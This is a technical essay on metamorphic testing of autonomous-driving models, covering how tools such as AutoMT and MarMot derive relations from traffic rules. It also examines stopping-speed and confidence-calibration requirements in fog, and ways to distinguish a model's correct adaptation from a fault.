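*AutoMT* attaches conditions automatically. It starts with 38 traffic rules from Germany and 72 from California. Three language models turn each rule into a sentence with a fixed form: *given* a type of road, *when* the tester makes a certain change, *then* the car should behave in a certain way. A rule about stopping at red lights becomes "given that the car approaches an intersection, when AutoMT adds a red light, then the car should slow down". The models choose the parts from a fixed vocabulary, which two experts on automated driving helped refine. The expected behaviours are to slow down, turn left, turn right or keep the current speed and steering.

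A language model then checks the drafts for each rule by answering three yes-or-no questions: whether the rule mentions all the parts, whether the relation agrees with the rule, and whether the parts fit together. *AutoMT* stores the draft with the fewest negative answers in a searchable database.

Next, a vision-language model uses the source images to describe the time of day, the weather, the road type and the objects around the car. *AutoMT* adds the speed and steering angle from the original recording. The search step uses this description to find a relation that fits the scene, giving priority to the relations used least.

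An image editor then makes the change, and a video generator turns the result into a short clip. Six driving models predict speed and steering for the original and altered versions. To pass a "slow down" relation, a model's new speed must fall below a band whose width depends on how much the six models' predictions vary. The band filters out small fluctuations but is unrelated to stopping distance.

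The researchers ran this procedure on 217 recordings from Germany and 167 from California. They counted a follow-up case as valid only if it passed three automatic checks.

| Check | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|
| The road type stayed the same | 98.9% | 97.7% |
| The requested change was visible | 46.4% | 50.2% |
| The parts of the relation were consistent | 89.8% | 98.3% |
| All three (valid) | 40.7% | 47.9% |

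The main cause of rejection was the image editor, which failed to make the requested change visible in about half of the cases. Relations written by experts had the same problem, with 50.4 percent of their cases valid in Germany and 38.8 percent in California. If the editor had always succeeded and the other failures had been independent of each other, about 89 percent of *AutoMT*'s German cases and 96 percent of its Californian ones would have been valid.

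Very detailed conditions gave worse results. The researchers also gave a language model the traffic rules without the fixed vocabulary. One of its relations applied to "a residential street with parked vehicles on both sides", which did not accurately describe the scene. Only 31.5 percent of the cases produced this way were valid in Germany, and 19.6 percent in California. *AutoMT*'s own conditions are much looser, and several of its published examples apply to "any roads".

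### A speed limit sign and a green light

The three checks do not establish that a relation is true for the car in the scene. Three experts on metamorphic testing compared *AutoMT*'s relations with the traffic rules, and they agreed or strongly agreed that the relation matched the rule in 93.3 percent of the German ratings and 94.4 percent of the Californian ones. Two of the exceptions concern the state of the car.

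The German rule forbids drivers from exceeding the posted speed limit. *AutoMT* turned it into a relation in which the tester adds a 50 km/h sign and the car should slow down. One expert strongly disagreed, because a car that is already below the limit has no reason to slow down. Under the Californian rule, a green light means go. In *AutoMT*'s version, the tester adds a green light at an intersection and the car should keep its current speed. A stationary car would have to stay stationary, although it should start moving.

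The traffic rules are sound, but *AutoMT* introduced a mistake when translating them. A speed limit sets an upper bound on the new speed (v₂ ≤ 50), while "slow down" requires the new speed to be lower than the old one (v₂ < v₁). The vocabulary of expected behaviours includes neither "stay below a limit" nor "start moving", so the language models had to substitute the nearest available behaviour.

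The researchers reply that the search step avoids both problems by selecting only scenes in which the car is above the limit or already moving. The search prompt does include an instruction to choose a relation that suits the car's speed. But the database has no field for a range of speeds, so a language model has to infer from the wording that a 50 km/h sign requires a car going faster than 50. None of the three validity checks measures how often it gets this right. Even when it does, a car that slows from 80 to 70 km/h is still 20 km/h over the limit.

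*AutoMT*'s relations led to more violations than the expert-written ones for all six models in both regions. For the VGG16 model in Germany, the violation rate was 27.8 percent with *AutoMT*'s relations and 16.2 percent with the expert-written ones. The researchers treat the higher rates as a sign of better fault detection, but false relations would also raise them, so they asked licensed drivers to judge a sample of the cases.

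### Three cars in fog

Suppose fog reduces the sight distance on a wet road to 30 m, and 43 km/h is the highest speed from which a car can stop within that distance. One car drives at 30 km/h in both the clear image and the foggy one. A second slows from 80 to 70 km/h, and a third slows from 80 to 43 km/h. The first and third cars are slow enough to stop in time. The second needs 68 m to stop and would hit an obstacle 30 m away at about 62 km/h.

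The table gives the verdicts of three relations. The invariance relation has a tolerance of 5 km/h.

| Car | Should it pass? | Invariance | "Slow down" | "Do not exceed the stopping speed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 30 km/h | Yes | Pass | Fail (wrong) | Pass |
| 80 to 70 km/h | No | Fail | Pass (wrong) | Fail |
| 80 to 43 km/h | Yes | Fail (wrong) | Pass | Pass |

The invariance requirement gives one wrong verdict. It also fails the second car for the wrong reason, since that car would have passed if it had stayed at 80 km/h.

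A condition on the car's speed corrects one of the two errors of "slow down". If the relation applies only to cars that were doing more than 43 km/h, it does not cover the first car. The second car still passes, because the condition limits which cars the relation covers and does not change how much they must slow down.

The relation in the last column gets all three right:

v₂ ≤ v_stop(x′)

Here v_stop(x′) is the stopping speed in the altered scene. This inequality does not contain v₁, so the tester does not need the source image. It is an ordinary requirement on a single output, which a tester can write only if they know something about the correct output.

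The source image is still useful for detecting overreaction. A car that stops dead in light mist satisfies the inequality, and so does one that crawls along at 10 km/h in all weather. To catch the first of these, the tester can add a second conditional relation:

if v₁ ≤ v_stop(x′) − m, then |v₂ − v₁| ≤ ε

The margin m excludes cars that are only just slow enough, since they may reasonably slow a little more. With a margin of 10 km/h, the relation requires the car at 30 km/h to keep its speed but allows a car at 40 km/h to slow down. The relation also assumes that the fog gives the driver no other reason to slow down, such as a lower speed limit or slower traffic ahead.

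### Grading the requirement by severity

A tester can also let the requirement depend on how severe the change is. A slight haze leaves the correct speed unchanged, but thicker fog lowers it. If the fog is too thick for the system to drive in, the car should stop safely or hand control to the driver. That limit comes from the system's operational design domain, the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to work.

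Suppose a car is driving at 60 km/h on a wet road, where it needs 52 m to stop, and its design domain requires at least 20 m of visibility.

| Sight distance after the change | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 52 m or more | Stay within 5 km/h of 60 km/h |
| 20 to 52 m | Do not exceed the stopping speed (33 to 60 km/h) |
| Less than 20 m | Stop safely or hand over to the driver |

The first boundary depends on the car's stopping distance. On the same road, a car at 80 km/h needs 85 m to stop, so it has to slow to 65 km/h in fog that leaves 60 m of visibility. A slower car that can already stop within 60 m doesn't have to change its speed. A setting such as "30 percent fog" in an editing program cannot serve as the grade because it gives neither the visibility in metres nor the car's stopping distance.

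The last boundary is abrupt, since the car may continue at 34 km/h with 21 m of sight but has to stop or hand over at 19 m. If the driver needs 5 seconds to take control, a car doing 33 km/h covers 46 m in that time, more than twice the distance it can see. A fair test would therefore accept a handover that begins before the sight distance falls to 20 m. It would also have to consider where the car stops, since stopping in a motorway lane in thick fog is dangerous.

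*AI-Augmented Metamorphic Testing for Comprehensive Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique, 2025) proposes using the design domain as a condition. The paper describes the domain by infrastructure, environment, operating constraints, time and connectivity, and divides the environment into weather, lighting, visibility and temperature. A relation applies only if both the source image and the altered image are inside the domain. If the image generator produces an image outside the domain, the procedure generates a new one.

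This avoids judging a system in conditions it was never meant to handle, but it also discards the images a tester would need to check whether the car stops or hands over control. Inside the domain, two of their three relations still require the planned path and the detected objects to stay almost the same, and the third expects the path to reverse when the lane does. The design domain alone does not determine when speed should fall, because fog with 30 m visibility can lie well inside it.

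### Learning the condition from test results

A tester could try to learn from examples when a relation holds, instead of calculating it. *Exploring a Test Data-Driven Method for Selecting and Constraining Metamorphic Relations* (Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called MetaTrimmer. It generates random inputs, alters them as each relation prescribes, runs the program on the original and altered inputs, and records which inputs violate the relation. A person then looks for what those inputs have in common.

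The researchers tried it on 25 short Python functions and six relations. One relation is that multiplying every number in a list by a positive constant should not lower the result. For a function that sums a list, this held every time when the numbers were positive, but failed in 54 percent of cases when the numbers were drawn from −15 to 15. It can fail because doubling a list that sums to −5 lowers the sum to −10. The relation therefore needs the condition that the sum is not negative.

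What a tester learns this way depends on the inputs. For an averaging function, a relation about adding a new element failed on every list of positive numbers but held in 80 percent of cases with the wider range. A tester who saw only the first result would have discarded the relation. Similarly, a tester whose recordings all came from streets with a 30 km/h limit might conclude that fog with 30 m visibility never requires a car to slow down.

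A more serious problem is that MetaTrimmer learns from the program under test. Duque-Torres and colleagues assume that if a program violates a relation every time, the relation does not apply to it. That is reasonable for a program known to be correct, but a driving model that never slowed down in fog would also violate "slow down" every time, and the tester would then drop the relation that had exposed the fault. The Epoch network failed the night-time test by Deng and colleagues on nearly every image, and by MetaTrimmer's logic the tester would have to find out what was special about the few images that passed.

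Learning the condition from human drivers avoids this circle. In the equation that Kyte and colleagues fitted to traffic in Idaho, for example, visibility affects speed only when it falls below a certain distance. But a condition learned from people also includes their mistakes, such as driving too fast to stop within the distance they can see.

*Towards a Complete Metamorphic Testing Pipeline* (2023), a research plan that includes MetaTrimmer, aims to automate the search for conditions, which was still done by hand at that point. Duque-Torres and colleagues also mention an approach by Castro-Cabrera and others that works in the opposite direction, starting from possible conditions and producing suitable inputs with a constraint solver, a program that finds values that meet given conditions. For driving, a simulator could similarly create scenes in which the car exceeds the stopping speed,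 so the tester would not have to search recordings for them.

### Measuring sight distance and grip

To apply the stopping-speed relation, the tester must know the sight distance, friction and reaction time in the altered scene. These determine the highest acceptable speed, which the tester must know before judging the model, so the condition itself now has the oracle problem. *AutoMT* does not solve this, because it asks its vision-language model to describe the weather in words but not to estimate the metres of visible road or a friction coefficient.

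For fog, the tester can sometimes calculate the sight distance. In uniform fog, the contrast of an object falls with its distance d in proportion to e^(−βd), where β measures the density of the fog. By a common convention, a large dark object disappears when 5 percent of its contrast remains, which happens at a distance of about 3/β. With β = 0.1 per metre, that is 30 m. A pedestrian in a grey coat starts with less contrast and disappears at a shorter distance. A tester who adds fog by this formula knows β, but also needs the distance to every point in the picture. Text-guided editors are less help; for example, the one that *AutoMT* uses to change the weather receives an instruction such as "make it rainy", which contains no measurement.

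Grip is harder to specify, because an edited photograph has no friction value. If 60 m of road is visible, the highest speed from which the car can stop within that distance is 65 km/h if the wet-looking road has a friction coefficient of 0.4 and 77 km/h if the coefficient is 0.6. If the shine is ice, that speed may be only 36 km/h. The tester can choose and state a value, but the driving model receives only the picture, and its output may reflect a different, reasonable value.

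A simulator has a friction value for every tyre, but that value may not match the rendered image. According to CARLA's *Python API reference* for version 0.9.11, weather settings affect only the colour camera, not the vehicles' physics or the other sensors. Each setting is independent, so more rain does not automatically make the road look wet or form puddles. Scenic, a language for describing simulated scenes, passes the same settings to CARLA and includes the same remark that rain and puddles affect only the camera. Later versions of CARLA may behave differently.

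In a simulator of this kind, a car doing 82 km/h in pouring rain can still stop in 60 m, while a real car on a wet road would need 88 m, so counting collisions would understate the danger. Training there would not teach a model that wet roads are slippery. Lidar also has the same range in simulated fog as in clear air, so keeping the same speed may be reasonable, within the simulation, for a system that uses it. Yousefizadeh and colleagues required Interfuser, which has lidar, to slow down in CARLA's rain. Unless they or their version of CARLA also reduced the grip, slowing down was less necessary in their tests than it would be in real rain.

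Testers can set the grip themselves. CARLA's *How to control vehicle physics* shows how to choose a friction value for each wheel, and CARLA also has a friction trigger, an area of road with its own value. The example values for the wheels go up to 4.5, which is far too high for the coefficient μ of an ordinary tyre on a road. To find the μ that the car actually experiences, the tester can brake hard from a known speed v, measure the braking distance d and calculate

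μ = v²/(2gd)

From 50 km/h, a braking distance of 14 m corresponds to a coefficient of 0.7, and 25 m corresponds to about 0.4.

The standard formats also keep weather and grip apart. The standards organisation ASAM publishes OpenSCENARIO, a file format for simulated drives. In version 1.2, ASAM's *Class RoadCondition* requires a friction factor and makes road wetness optional, while *Class Weather* covers rain, fog and light. An author can therefore specify heavy rain with the friction of a dry road. Some simulators link the two. monoDrive's *Weather*, a page by the maker of a commercial simulator, describes weather that changes both visual and physical effects.

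Rough measurements are enough for the clearest cases. Suppose the tester of the three cars knows only that the sight distance is between 25 and 35 m and the friction coefficient between 0.3 and 0.5. With a reaction time of 1 second, the stopping speed then lies between 34 and 51 km/h. The car at 30 km/h passes and the car at 70 km/h fails whatever the true values are. The tester can't judge the car at 43 km/h without more precise measurements of the road.

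## Relations for confidence when the view gets worse

Fog can change the confidence a model should report, as well as the speed at which the car should drive. Many detectors give each object they report a confidence from 0 to 1, which should match the probability that the object is really there.

### Why unchanged confidence means overconfidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its outputs that are correct. Suppose a detector reports 100 objects in clear air, each with a confidence of 0.95, and 95 of them exist, so it is calibrated in these conditions. In fog it again reports 100 objects at 0.95, but only 70 exist. The calibration gap, the difference between confidence and accuracy, is then 25 percentage points. To stay calibrated, the detector has to lower its confidence to 0.70, but that change counts as a fault under an invariance relation with a tolerance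 of 0.05.

If a detector's accuracy differs by 0.25 between clear air and fog but its confidence differs by at most 0.05, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is at least 0.10 in one or both conditions. This follows from the same bound, (d − ε)/2, that applies to speeds, and it holds for any confidence values within that limit.

The error matters because other software acts on the confidence. Suppose the car brakes hard for any detection above 0.9. Then 5 of 100 such detections cause needless braking in clear air, and 30 do in fog. If the confidence fell to 0.70 in fog, the planner could slow the car gently while the cameras collected more images.

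Researchers usually summarise calibration as the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a model's outputs into bins by confidence and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in bin b, N is the total, and acc_b and conf_b are the accuracy and average confidence in the bin. This average can hide the effect of fog. A detector that gave all 200 objects in the example a confidence of 0.825 would have an ECE of zero, because 165 of the 200 exist. But it would be 12.5 points underconfident in clear air and 12.5 points overconfident in fog. A tester therefore has to calculate the error separately for each condition.

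### Calibration bounds for invariant models

An invariant model that predicts a number, such as a speed, has a smallest possible error when the correct answers differ. Berman, Ginesin and colleagues (2025), in *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions*, extend this result to the uncertainty that a model states. They consider models that return a prediction and a variance s, the average squared error that the model expects. Such a model is calibrated if its squared errors really do average s. The researchers measure departures from this by the squared difference between s and the actual squared error, divided by s². They prove that for an invariant model

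calibration error ≥ ∫₀^m r(s) (s − m)²/s² ds

where r(s) describes how often the model states the variance s. To find m, they take each stated variance in turn, calculate the smallest average squared error that an invariant model could have on those inputs, and choose the lowest result. Since the true error is never below m, any stated variance below m is too small, and the integral adds up these shortfalls.

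In the earlier example, the road is dry half the time (82 km/h) and wet half the time (65 km/h). The best single speed is always wrong by 8.5 km/h, so m is 8.5² = 72.25. If the model outputs a typical error of 3 km/h, s is 9 and the bound is about 49, whereas a calibrated model would score zero. The model can avoid this only by outputting a typical error of at least 8.5 km/h, even on the dry road, where a model that used the weather could correctly output a much smaller one.

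The theorem assumes that the model is exactly invariant under a group of changes, that each input has one correct answer, and that the model is used on the same kind of data it was trained on. As with the error bound, the example does not need a group. Berman and colleagues also give a lower bound for models that choose between labels, but it counts only confidences that are too low, so it does not capture the overconfidence that is the danger in fog.

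In one of their experiments, none of which use driving images, a network had to label points arranged in spirals without using the points' height, and the researchers varied how often height mattered. When it mattered for most points, accuracy fell below about 70 percent and the ECE reached 25 percent. An ordinary network's results hardly changed. The researchers designed this data set to show that a wrong invariance can harm calibration, so the result does not show how often that happens.

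In galaxy classification, where the correct label does not depend on the image's orientation, networks that were less affected by orientation were more accurate, but their calibration error did not fall steadily. Similarly, a driving model that is correctly unaffected by light cloud may still give the wrong confidence.

In another experiment, networks had to predict arrows that followed an exact rule. A network with the wrong built-in symmetry predicted arrows of almost no length with a very large variance, as if the arrows were random. A model that must ignore rain could make the same mistake and predict a large variance for the correct speed, even though rain explains why that speed differs.

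### Detectors in fog, rain, snow and darkness

Recent measurements confirm that accuracy falls when the view gets worse. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime images and tested them on real images of fog, rain, snow and night. They scored each detector by mean average precision, which rewards finding objects and penalises false detections. The largest fall, 62.9 percent, was at night. The detector DETR did worst, keeping an average of 69 percent of its clear-weather score across the four conditions.

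The researchers also measured ECE, which was lowest for detectors of the widely used YOLO family. ECE covers only the objects a detector reports, so a low value does not mean that the detector copes well with the weather. A detector that missed half the pedestrians in fog could still have an ECE of zero.

The test images came from a different collection than the training images and were recorded in a different country, so some of the fall may not be due to weather. Some groups were also very small. For example, the researchers found buses the most sensitive to conditions, but their fog images contain only 23 buses.

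*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) is mainly about missed objects. A detector gives every possible object a score, and the software discards those that score below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold for a ready-made YOLO detector on clear days so that it would miss no more than 20 percent of objects. With the same threshold, the detector missed 28 to 36 percent at night. Lowering the threshold enough to get back to 20 percent produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image.

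They set the thresholds by a method called conformal risk control. For n calibration images with an average miss rate R(τ) at threshold τ, it chooses the highest threshold that satisfies

n R(τ)/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the permitted miss rate. With 100 images and a limit of 20 percent, the miss rate on the calibration images may be at most 19.2 percent. The small margin guarantees the limit on average for new images of the same kind. The guarantee does not carry over from day to night. On a second set of images, one threshold for all weather missed 25.1 percent of objects in fog, while separate thresholds kept the rate below 20 percent in every kind of weather. Using separate thresholds requires the car to recognise the weather, and the researchers' camera-based estimators could not reliably pick out fog.

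Taylor and colleagues therefore propose a rule that uses calibrated probabilities instead. Let λ be the number of false alarms that a user would accept to avoid one missed object. Discarding an object that exists with probability p has an expected cost of λp, and keeping it costs 1 − p, so the software should keep it when

p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

For λ = 9 the cut-off is 0.1. For hard braking, a user might consider a false alarm four times as bad as a miss, which puts the cut-off at 0.8. The rule works only if p changes with the conditions. The detector that still outputs 0.95 in fog would trigger the brakes, but the correct figure of 0.70 would not. The rule has so far been presented with a plan for testing it.

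The three researchers summarise older studies that found the same two problems. In 2023, Oksuz and colleagues tested a detector on street scenes from a different dataset than the one it was trained on. It missed 58.1 percent of the objects, although only 13.2 percent of its detections were wrong. In 2024, Kuzucu and colleagues nearly halved a detector's calibration error on artificially foggy streets by adjusting its confidence after training. The fog still made the detector worse at locating objects, because adjusting the confidence does not make the images clearer.

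### Partly and fully hidden objects

How an obstruction affects a detection depends on whether any of the object is still visible. If a van hides only a pedestrian's legs, the detector should still report her, perhaps with a confidence of 0.75 instead of 0.95. If the van covers her completely, a detector that works on single images has no evidence that she is there, so reporting nothing is correct.

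Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise*, asked the language model GPT-4 for eight metamorphic relations for a vehicle's perception system. One of them requires the system to keep detecting partly hidden objects. This is reasonable as long as enough of the object is visible, and it allows the system's confidence to fall. If a tester applied the relation to fully hidden objects, the system would have to guess.

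In their marking scheme for relations, the researchers deduct points for uncertain words such as "may" in the expected output. This discourages vague rules, but a tester needs to allow that the confidence may fall when the view gets worse. An inequality can allow this precisely by limiting how far the confidence may rise.

Systems that follow objects over time need a stricter test. If the cameras saw the pedestrian walk behind the van, the system should keep a record of her until it can see that she has left. Her position becomes less certain while she is hidden. At 1.5 metres per second, she could be up to 3 metres from where she disappeared after 2 seconds out of view. A tester can require the system to keep the record and expand the area where she might be.

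In both cases the planner should allow for someone behind the van, whether or not the cameras ever saw her. If the car sped up as soon as the detection disappeared, the planner would be at fault, not the detector. A test of a fully hidden object should therefore accept the missing detection but still check the car's speed and lateral gap.

### A rule that confidence must not rise

A directional relation for confidence can require that it not rise as visibility falls. If c_i(x) is the confidence for object i in the source image, the relation is

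c_i(x′) ≤ c_i(x) + ε

for every object that is less visible in the follow-up image x′. An object that the detector does not report has a confidence of zero, so the relation accepts the disappearance of a fully hidden pedestrian.

The tester has to compare confidence object by object, because averages can mislead. Suppose a detector reports 50 nearby objects at 0.95 and 50 distant ones at 0.65, an average of 0.80. Fog hides all the distant objects and lowers the confidence for the nearby ones to 0.90. The average over the reported objects rises to 0.90, although the confidence for each of them has fallen.

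The relation is easy to satisfy. The table applies it to four hypothetical detectors, along with two further requirements: the calibration gap must be no more than 5 points in each condition, and at least 90 percent of detections must be correct in clear air.

| Detector | Clear air | Fog | Confidence does not rise | Calibrated | Accurate in clear air |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers its confidence correctly | 95% correct at 0.95 | 70% correct at 0.70 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
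| Keeps its confidence | 95% correct at 0.95 | 70% correct at 0.95 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Is unsure of everything | 95% correct at 0.10 | 70% correct at 0.10 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Is often wrong but calibrated | 50% correct at 0.50 | 40% correct at 0.40 | Pass | Pass | Fail |

All four detectors pass the directional relation, but only the one in the top row meets all three requirements. A detector that reports one obvious lorry and misses everything else could still meet them, so the tester also needs to require that a minimum share of objects is found.

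Checking calibration and accuracy requires labels. For objects that remain visible, the tester can copy the labels from the source image, since adding fog does not change the objects' positions. With enough labelled images, the tester can rely mainly on the calibration check, which catches overconfidence that the directional relation misses. The directional relation is mainly useful without labels, where it can expose a detector that becomes more confident as the fog thickens.

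A relation that requires confidence to fall when the view gets worse is valid only if the change makes the object harder for the sensor being tested to see. Darkness does not always do this. Lidar supplies its own light, so it may detect a pedestrian as well at night as by day, and requiring its confidence to fall would be wrong. An infrared camera may show the pedestrian more clearly at night, when the road behind her is cooler, so its confidence may correctly rise. Even to an ordinary camera, a lit traffic light can stand out better against a dark sky.

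### Warnings while the car drives

A car on the road has no labels and no clear-weather version of the foggy scene in front of it. *MarMot* estimates a driving model's reliability without either, by checking metamorphic relations during the drive. The model's steering angle for the original camera image controls the car. *MarMot* also runs the model on a slightly changed copy of each image and measures how far that steering angle is from the expected one.

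Four of *MarMot*'s five relations require the steering to stay nearly the same when the image is darkened, blurred, given noise or changed in contrast. The fifth mirrors the image, which should reverse the steering. If a model steers 5 degrees left in fog, it should steer 5 degrees right on the mirrored image. If it steers 1 degree left instead, the uncertainty score is 6 degrees. *MarMot* combines the scores of the last ten images, giving recent ones more weight, so that a single odd image is less likely to raise an alarm. In the experiments, the alarm threshold was 10 percent above the highest score on a set of normal drives.

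This use of invariance largely avoids the objection to weather tests. Both images show the same fog, and a slight blur gives a driver no reason to steer differently. But these small changes can have large effects in bad conditions. *MarMot* darkens an image by subtracting 77 from pixel values that range from 0 to 255, so on a dark road it could turn much of the picture black. The monitor might then raise an alarm because of its own change to the image.

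The researchers tested *MarMot* on a small robot that followed tape on a floor and on recordings from a driving simulator. They counted how many departures from the track or road each method warned of, and compared the results with those of SelfOracle, an older monitor that learns to reconstruct normal images and raises an alarm when it reconstructs a new one badly. The table gives the best result in each group of methods, with the robot's two tracks shown separately.

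| Cause of the failure | *MarMot*, mirrored image | *MarMot*, other four relations | SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, digitally altered images | 35% and 65% | 15% and 33% | 17% and 27% |
| Robot, faulty driving model | 100% and 100% | 83% and 83% | 12% and 9% |
| Simulator, bad weather or darkness | 54% | 34% | 100% |
| Simulator, faulty driving model | 43% | 88% | 79% |

*MarMot* was good at exposing badly trained models but missed nearly half of the failures in simulated weather. The best version of SelfOracle detected all of the simulated weather failures and raised false alarms in 17 percent of normal drives. The mirrored image raised them in 20 percent, but that was only two of ten drives. On the robot, the same version of SelfOracle detected at most 10 percent of the failures in any group, so its success in the simulator may not carry over to other cameras and roads.

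Part of *MarMot*'s advantage with faulty models may come from having more time to raise an alarm. The robot took 20 to 40 seconds on average to leave the track with a faulty model, but only 5 to 7 seconds after an image alteration began.

A model can also be consistently wrong. If it steered straight ahead on every foggy image, it would satisfy all five relations and score zero, even though the car would leave the road at the next bend. A low score therefore does not justify high confidence. The score is also an angle, so a planner cannot use it as a probability. The researchers suggest that after an alarm the car could slow down, stop or hand control to a human driver. In their system, a violated relation is a reason for caution even when the steering angle that controls the car is right.

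## Telling a correct adaptation from a fault

A driving model that violates a metamorphic relation may be at fault, but the violation can also have three other causes. The altered image may be unrealistic. For example, an image editor meant to add only fog may also bend a straight road to the left, and a model that then steers left is responding correctly to the image. The relation may not apply to the scene, as when a tester adds a 50 km/h sign and requires a lower speed from a car already doing 40. The new output may also be a correct adaptation. If fog cuts the sight distance on a wet road from 60 to 30 m, a car that slows from 65 to 43 km/h violates a relation that requires the same speed. If the car instead speeds up to 80 km/h, it violates the same relation because of a fault.

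A different check separates each pair of explanations.

| Possible explanations | Check |
|---|---|
| Unrealistic image or fault | Make the same change with another image generator, or find real photographs of it. A fault should recur. |
| Unrealistic image or correct adaptation | Have people compare the two images. If only the weather differs, the model is not reacting to a distorted road. |
| Unrealistic image or relation that does not apply | Look at the source scene and the car's speed. If they already break the relation's condition, a better image will not help. |
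| Relation that does not apply or correct adaptation | Compare the source scene with the condition. If it meets the condition but the altered scene calls for a different output, the model is adapting. |
| Relation that does not apply or fault | Compare the new output with a limit that does not depend on the old one, such as the 50 km/h on the sign. |
| Correct adaptation or fault | Work out which outputs are acceptable in the altered scene, and test what the model is responding to. |

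The last check is the hardest because it requires some knowledge of the correct output. Two explanations can both be true, for example if a model brakes far too hard in badly drawn fog.

### Looking for a pattern in the violations

Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues (2023), in *Bug or not Bug?*, tried to determine automatically whether a violation comes from a fault or from a relation that does not fit the input. They tested a toy calculator on 100 random pairs of numbers from 0 to 9. Under one relation, multiplying both numbers by the same constant above 1 should increase the result. For addition, this failed only when both numbers were 0. For subtraction, it failed whenever the first number was smaller than the second, because multiplying a negative result lowers it. A data-mining program found this pattern by searching the test log for conditions that always accompanied a violation.

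A tester of driving models could search for patterns in the same way. If every violation of "slow down in fog" came from a car doing less than 43 km/h, the relation would probably need a condition on speed. But a pattern does not prove that the relation is wrong, because the model might have a fault that appears only in certain conditions, such as on wet roads at night.

The method deals with this by having a person look for an obvious fault first and repeat the whole procedure until the fault is gone. Faults are easy to spot in a calculator, because anyone can see that 3 − 5 is not 7, but the original problem was that faults in driving speeds are hard to recognise.

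### Why repetition and size are not enough

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports a manual inspection of 967 violations from tests of three language models, of which 62 percent were judged to be real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was an input change that altered the text too much or too little. In one case, a program meant to add a small spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul". Only one violation came from a relation that made no sense for its input. Such relations may be more common in driving tests, because requiring the same answer after a small rewording is easier to justify than requiring the same speed after a snowfall.

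The researchers also ran the failed tests nine more times. Among the violations they had inspected, 21 percent of the real faults and 23 percent of the false alarms occurred in all ten runs, compared with 46 percent of the false alarms caused by a bad input change. Repeating a test is therefore least useful for identifying false alarms caused by bad inputs.

The size of a change in output doesn't reliably distinguish a correct adaptation from a fault either. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) sorts changes in a robot's output into minor, small, moderate and large, and counts only the last two as violations. It recommends that experts set the boundaries for each use. This filters out harmless variation but, like a wider tolerance, it passes a car that ignores fog, because the car's output doesn't change.

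### Checking the images

Software can catch some bad images. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a check in which a neural network marks the road in the original and altered images. The check scores the similarity of the two marked areas from 0 to 1 and rejects the altered image if the score is below 0.9.

The researchers showed people 108 pairs of images and asked whether the road had the same shape in both. At least two thirds of the participants agreed on an answer for 87 pairs. Judged against those answers, the software wrongly rejected 16 altered images, and 3 of the 51 it accepted (about 6 percent) were invalid. The check covers only the road's shape, so it would accept an image in which fog hid a pedestrian.

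The researchers also excluded snow before the test because the lower friction might require a different steering angle. They kept fog, smoke and night, which is reasonable for the lane-keeping systems they tested but would not be for a test of speed.

Bad images and false relations account for a larger share of reported failures as driving models improve. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) cites an earlier finding by Riccio and Tonella that error-causing artificial inputs are more likely to be invalid when the system under test is good. The same reasoning applies to false relations. Suppose a relation is false for 50 of 1,000 image pairs, and two models both adapt correctly on those 50, which the test counts as violations. If the weaker model has real faults on 200 other pairs, 20 percent of its violations are false alarms. If the better model has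 real faults on only 10 other pairs, the share is 83 percent.

### How often drivers agreed with AutoMT

*AutoMT*, which turns traffic rules into relations, asked 15 licensed drivers to judge a random sample of 118 pairs. Each driver saw the original and altered versions of a scene and rated, on a five-point scale, how reasonable the model's predicted speed or steering was after the change. Ratings above the midpoint counted as reasonable.

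| | Drivers found the prediction reasonable | Drivers did not |
|---|---|---|
| The model satisfied the relation | 36.9% | 19.0% |
| The model violated the relation | 14.8% | 29.3% |

The drivers agreed with the tool's results in 66.2 percent of cases, compared with about 50 percent expected if the tool had flagged the same share of cases at random. The tool flagged 44.1 percent of all cases as violations, and the drivers disputed about a third of these (14.8 of 44.1 percentage points). It also missed 39 percent of the predictions that the drivers did not find reasonable (19.0 of 48.3 percentage points). Some of these misses may reflect indecision, because a neutral rating did not count as reasonable.

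The drivers also disagreed with each other. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25. For a yes-or-no question with evenly divided answers, two drivers with that kappa would agree about 63 percent of the time. This comparison is rough because the researchers calculated kappa from five-point ratings, but it suggests that the relations' results matched the drivers' judgements about as often as the drivers agreed with each other. The study shows that a violation alone is weak evidence of a fault that drivers would recognise, but because of the drivers' disagreement, it cannot establish that a third of the violations were false alarms.

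Some of the disagreement may come from the images. The same drivers rated how realistic the altered videos were, and 64.5 percent of the cases scored above the middle of the scale. Some drivers complained of blurred pictures or noticed that trees had disappeared. Comparing the disputed verdicts for realistic and unrealistic videos would help to distinguish disagreements caused by poor images from those caused by faulty relations.

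### Snow and a red light

In one case, *AutoMT* added snow to a scene and the model kept its speed. This violated a relation that required the car to slow down, but the drivers thought the conditions were safe enough for a steady speed. The researchers attributed the disagreement to different driving habits and argued that, in principle, a car should slow down in snow to stay safe.

Either side could be right, depending on the car's speed, the sight distance and the grip. With a reaction time of 1 second, a car doing 30 km/h can stop within 44 m even on ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, so it does not need to slow down if the sight distance is 60 m. At 50 km/h on the same ice it needs 112 m, so it should slow down even if every driver in the study approved of its speed. Neither the reply nor the drivers' approval settles the matter. The reply restates the general rule behind the relation.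 The drivers could not feel the grip from a video, and the traffic measurements from Idaho suggest that people often drive too fast for the distance they can see.

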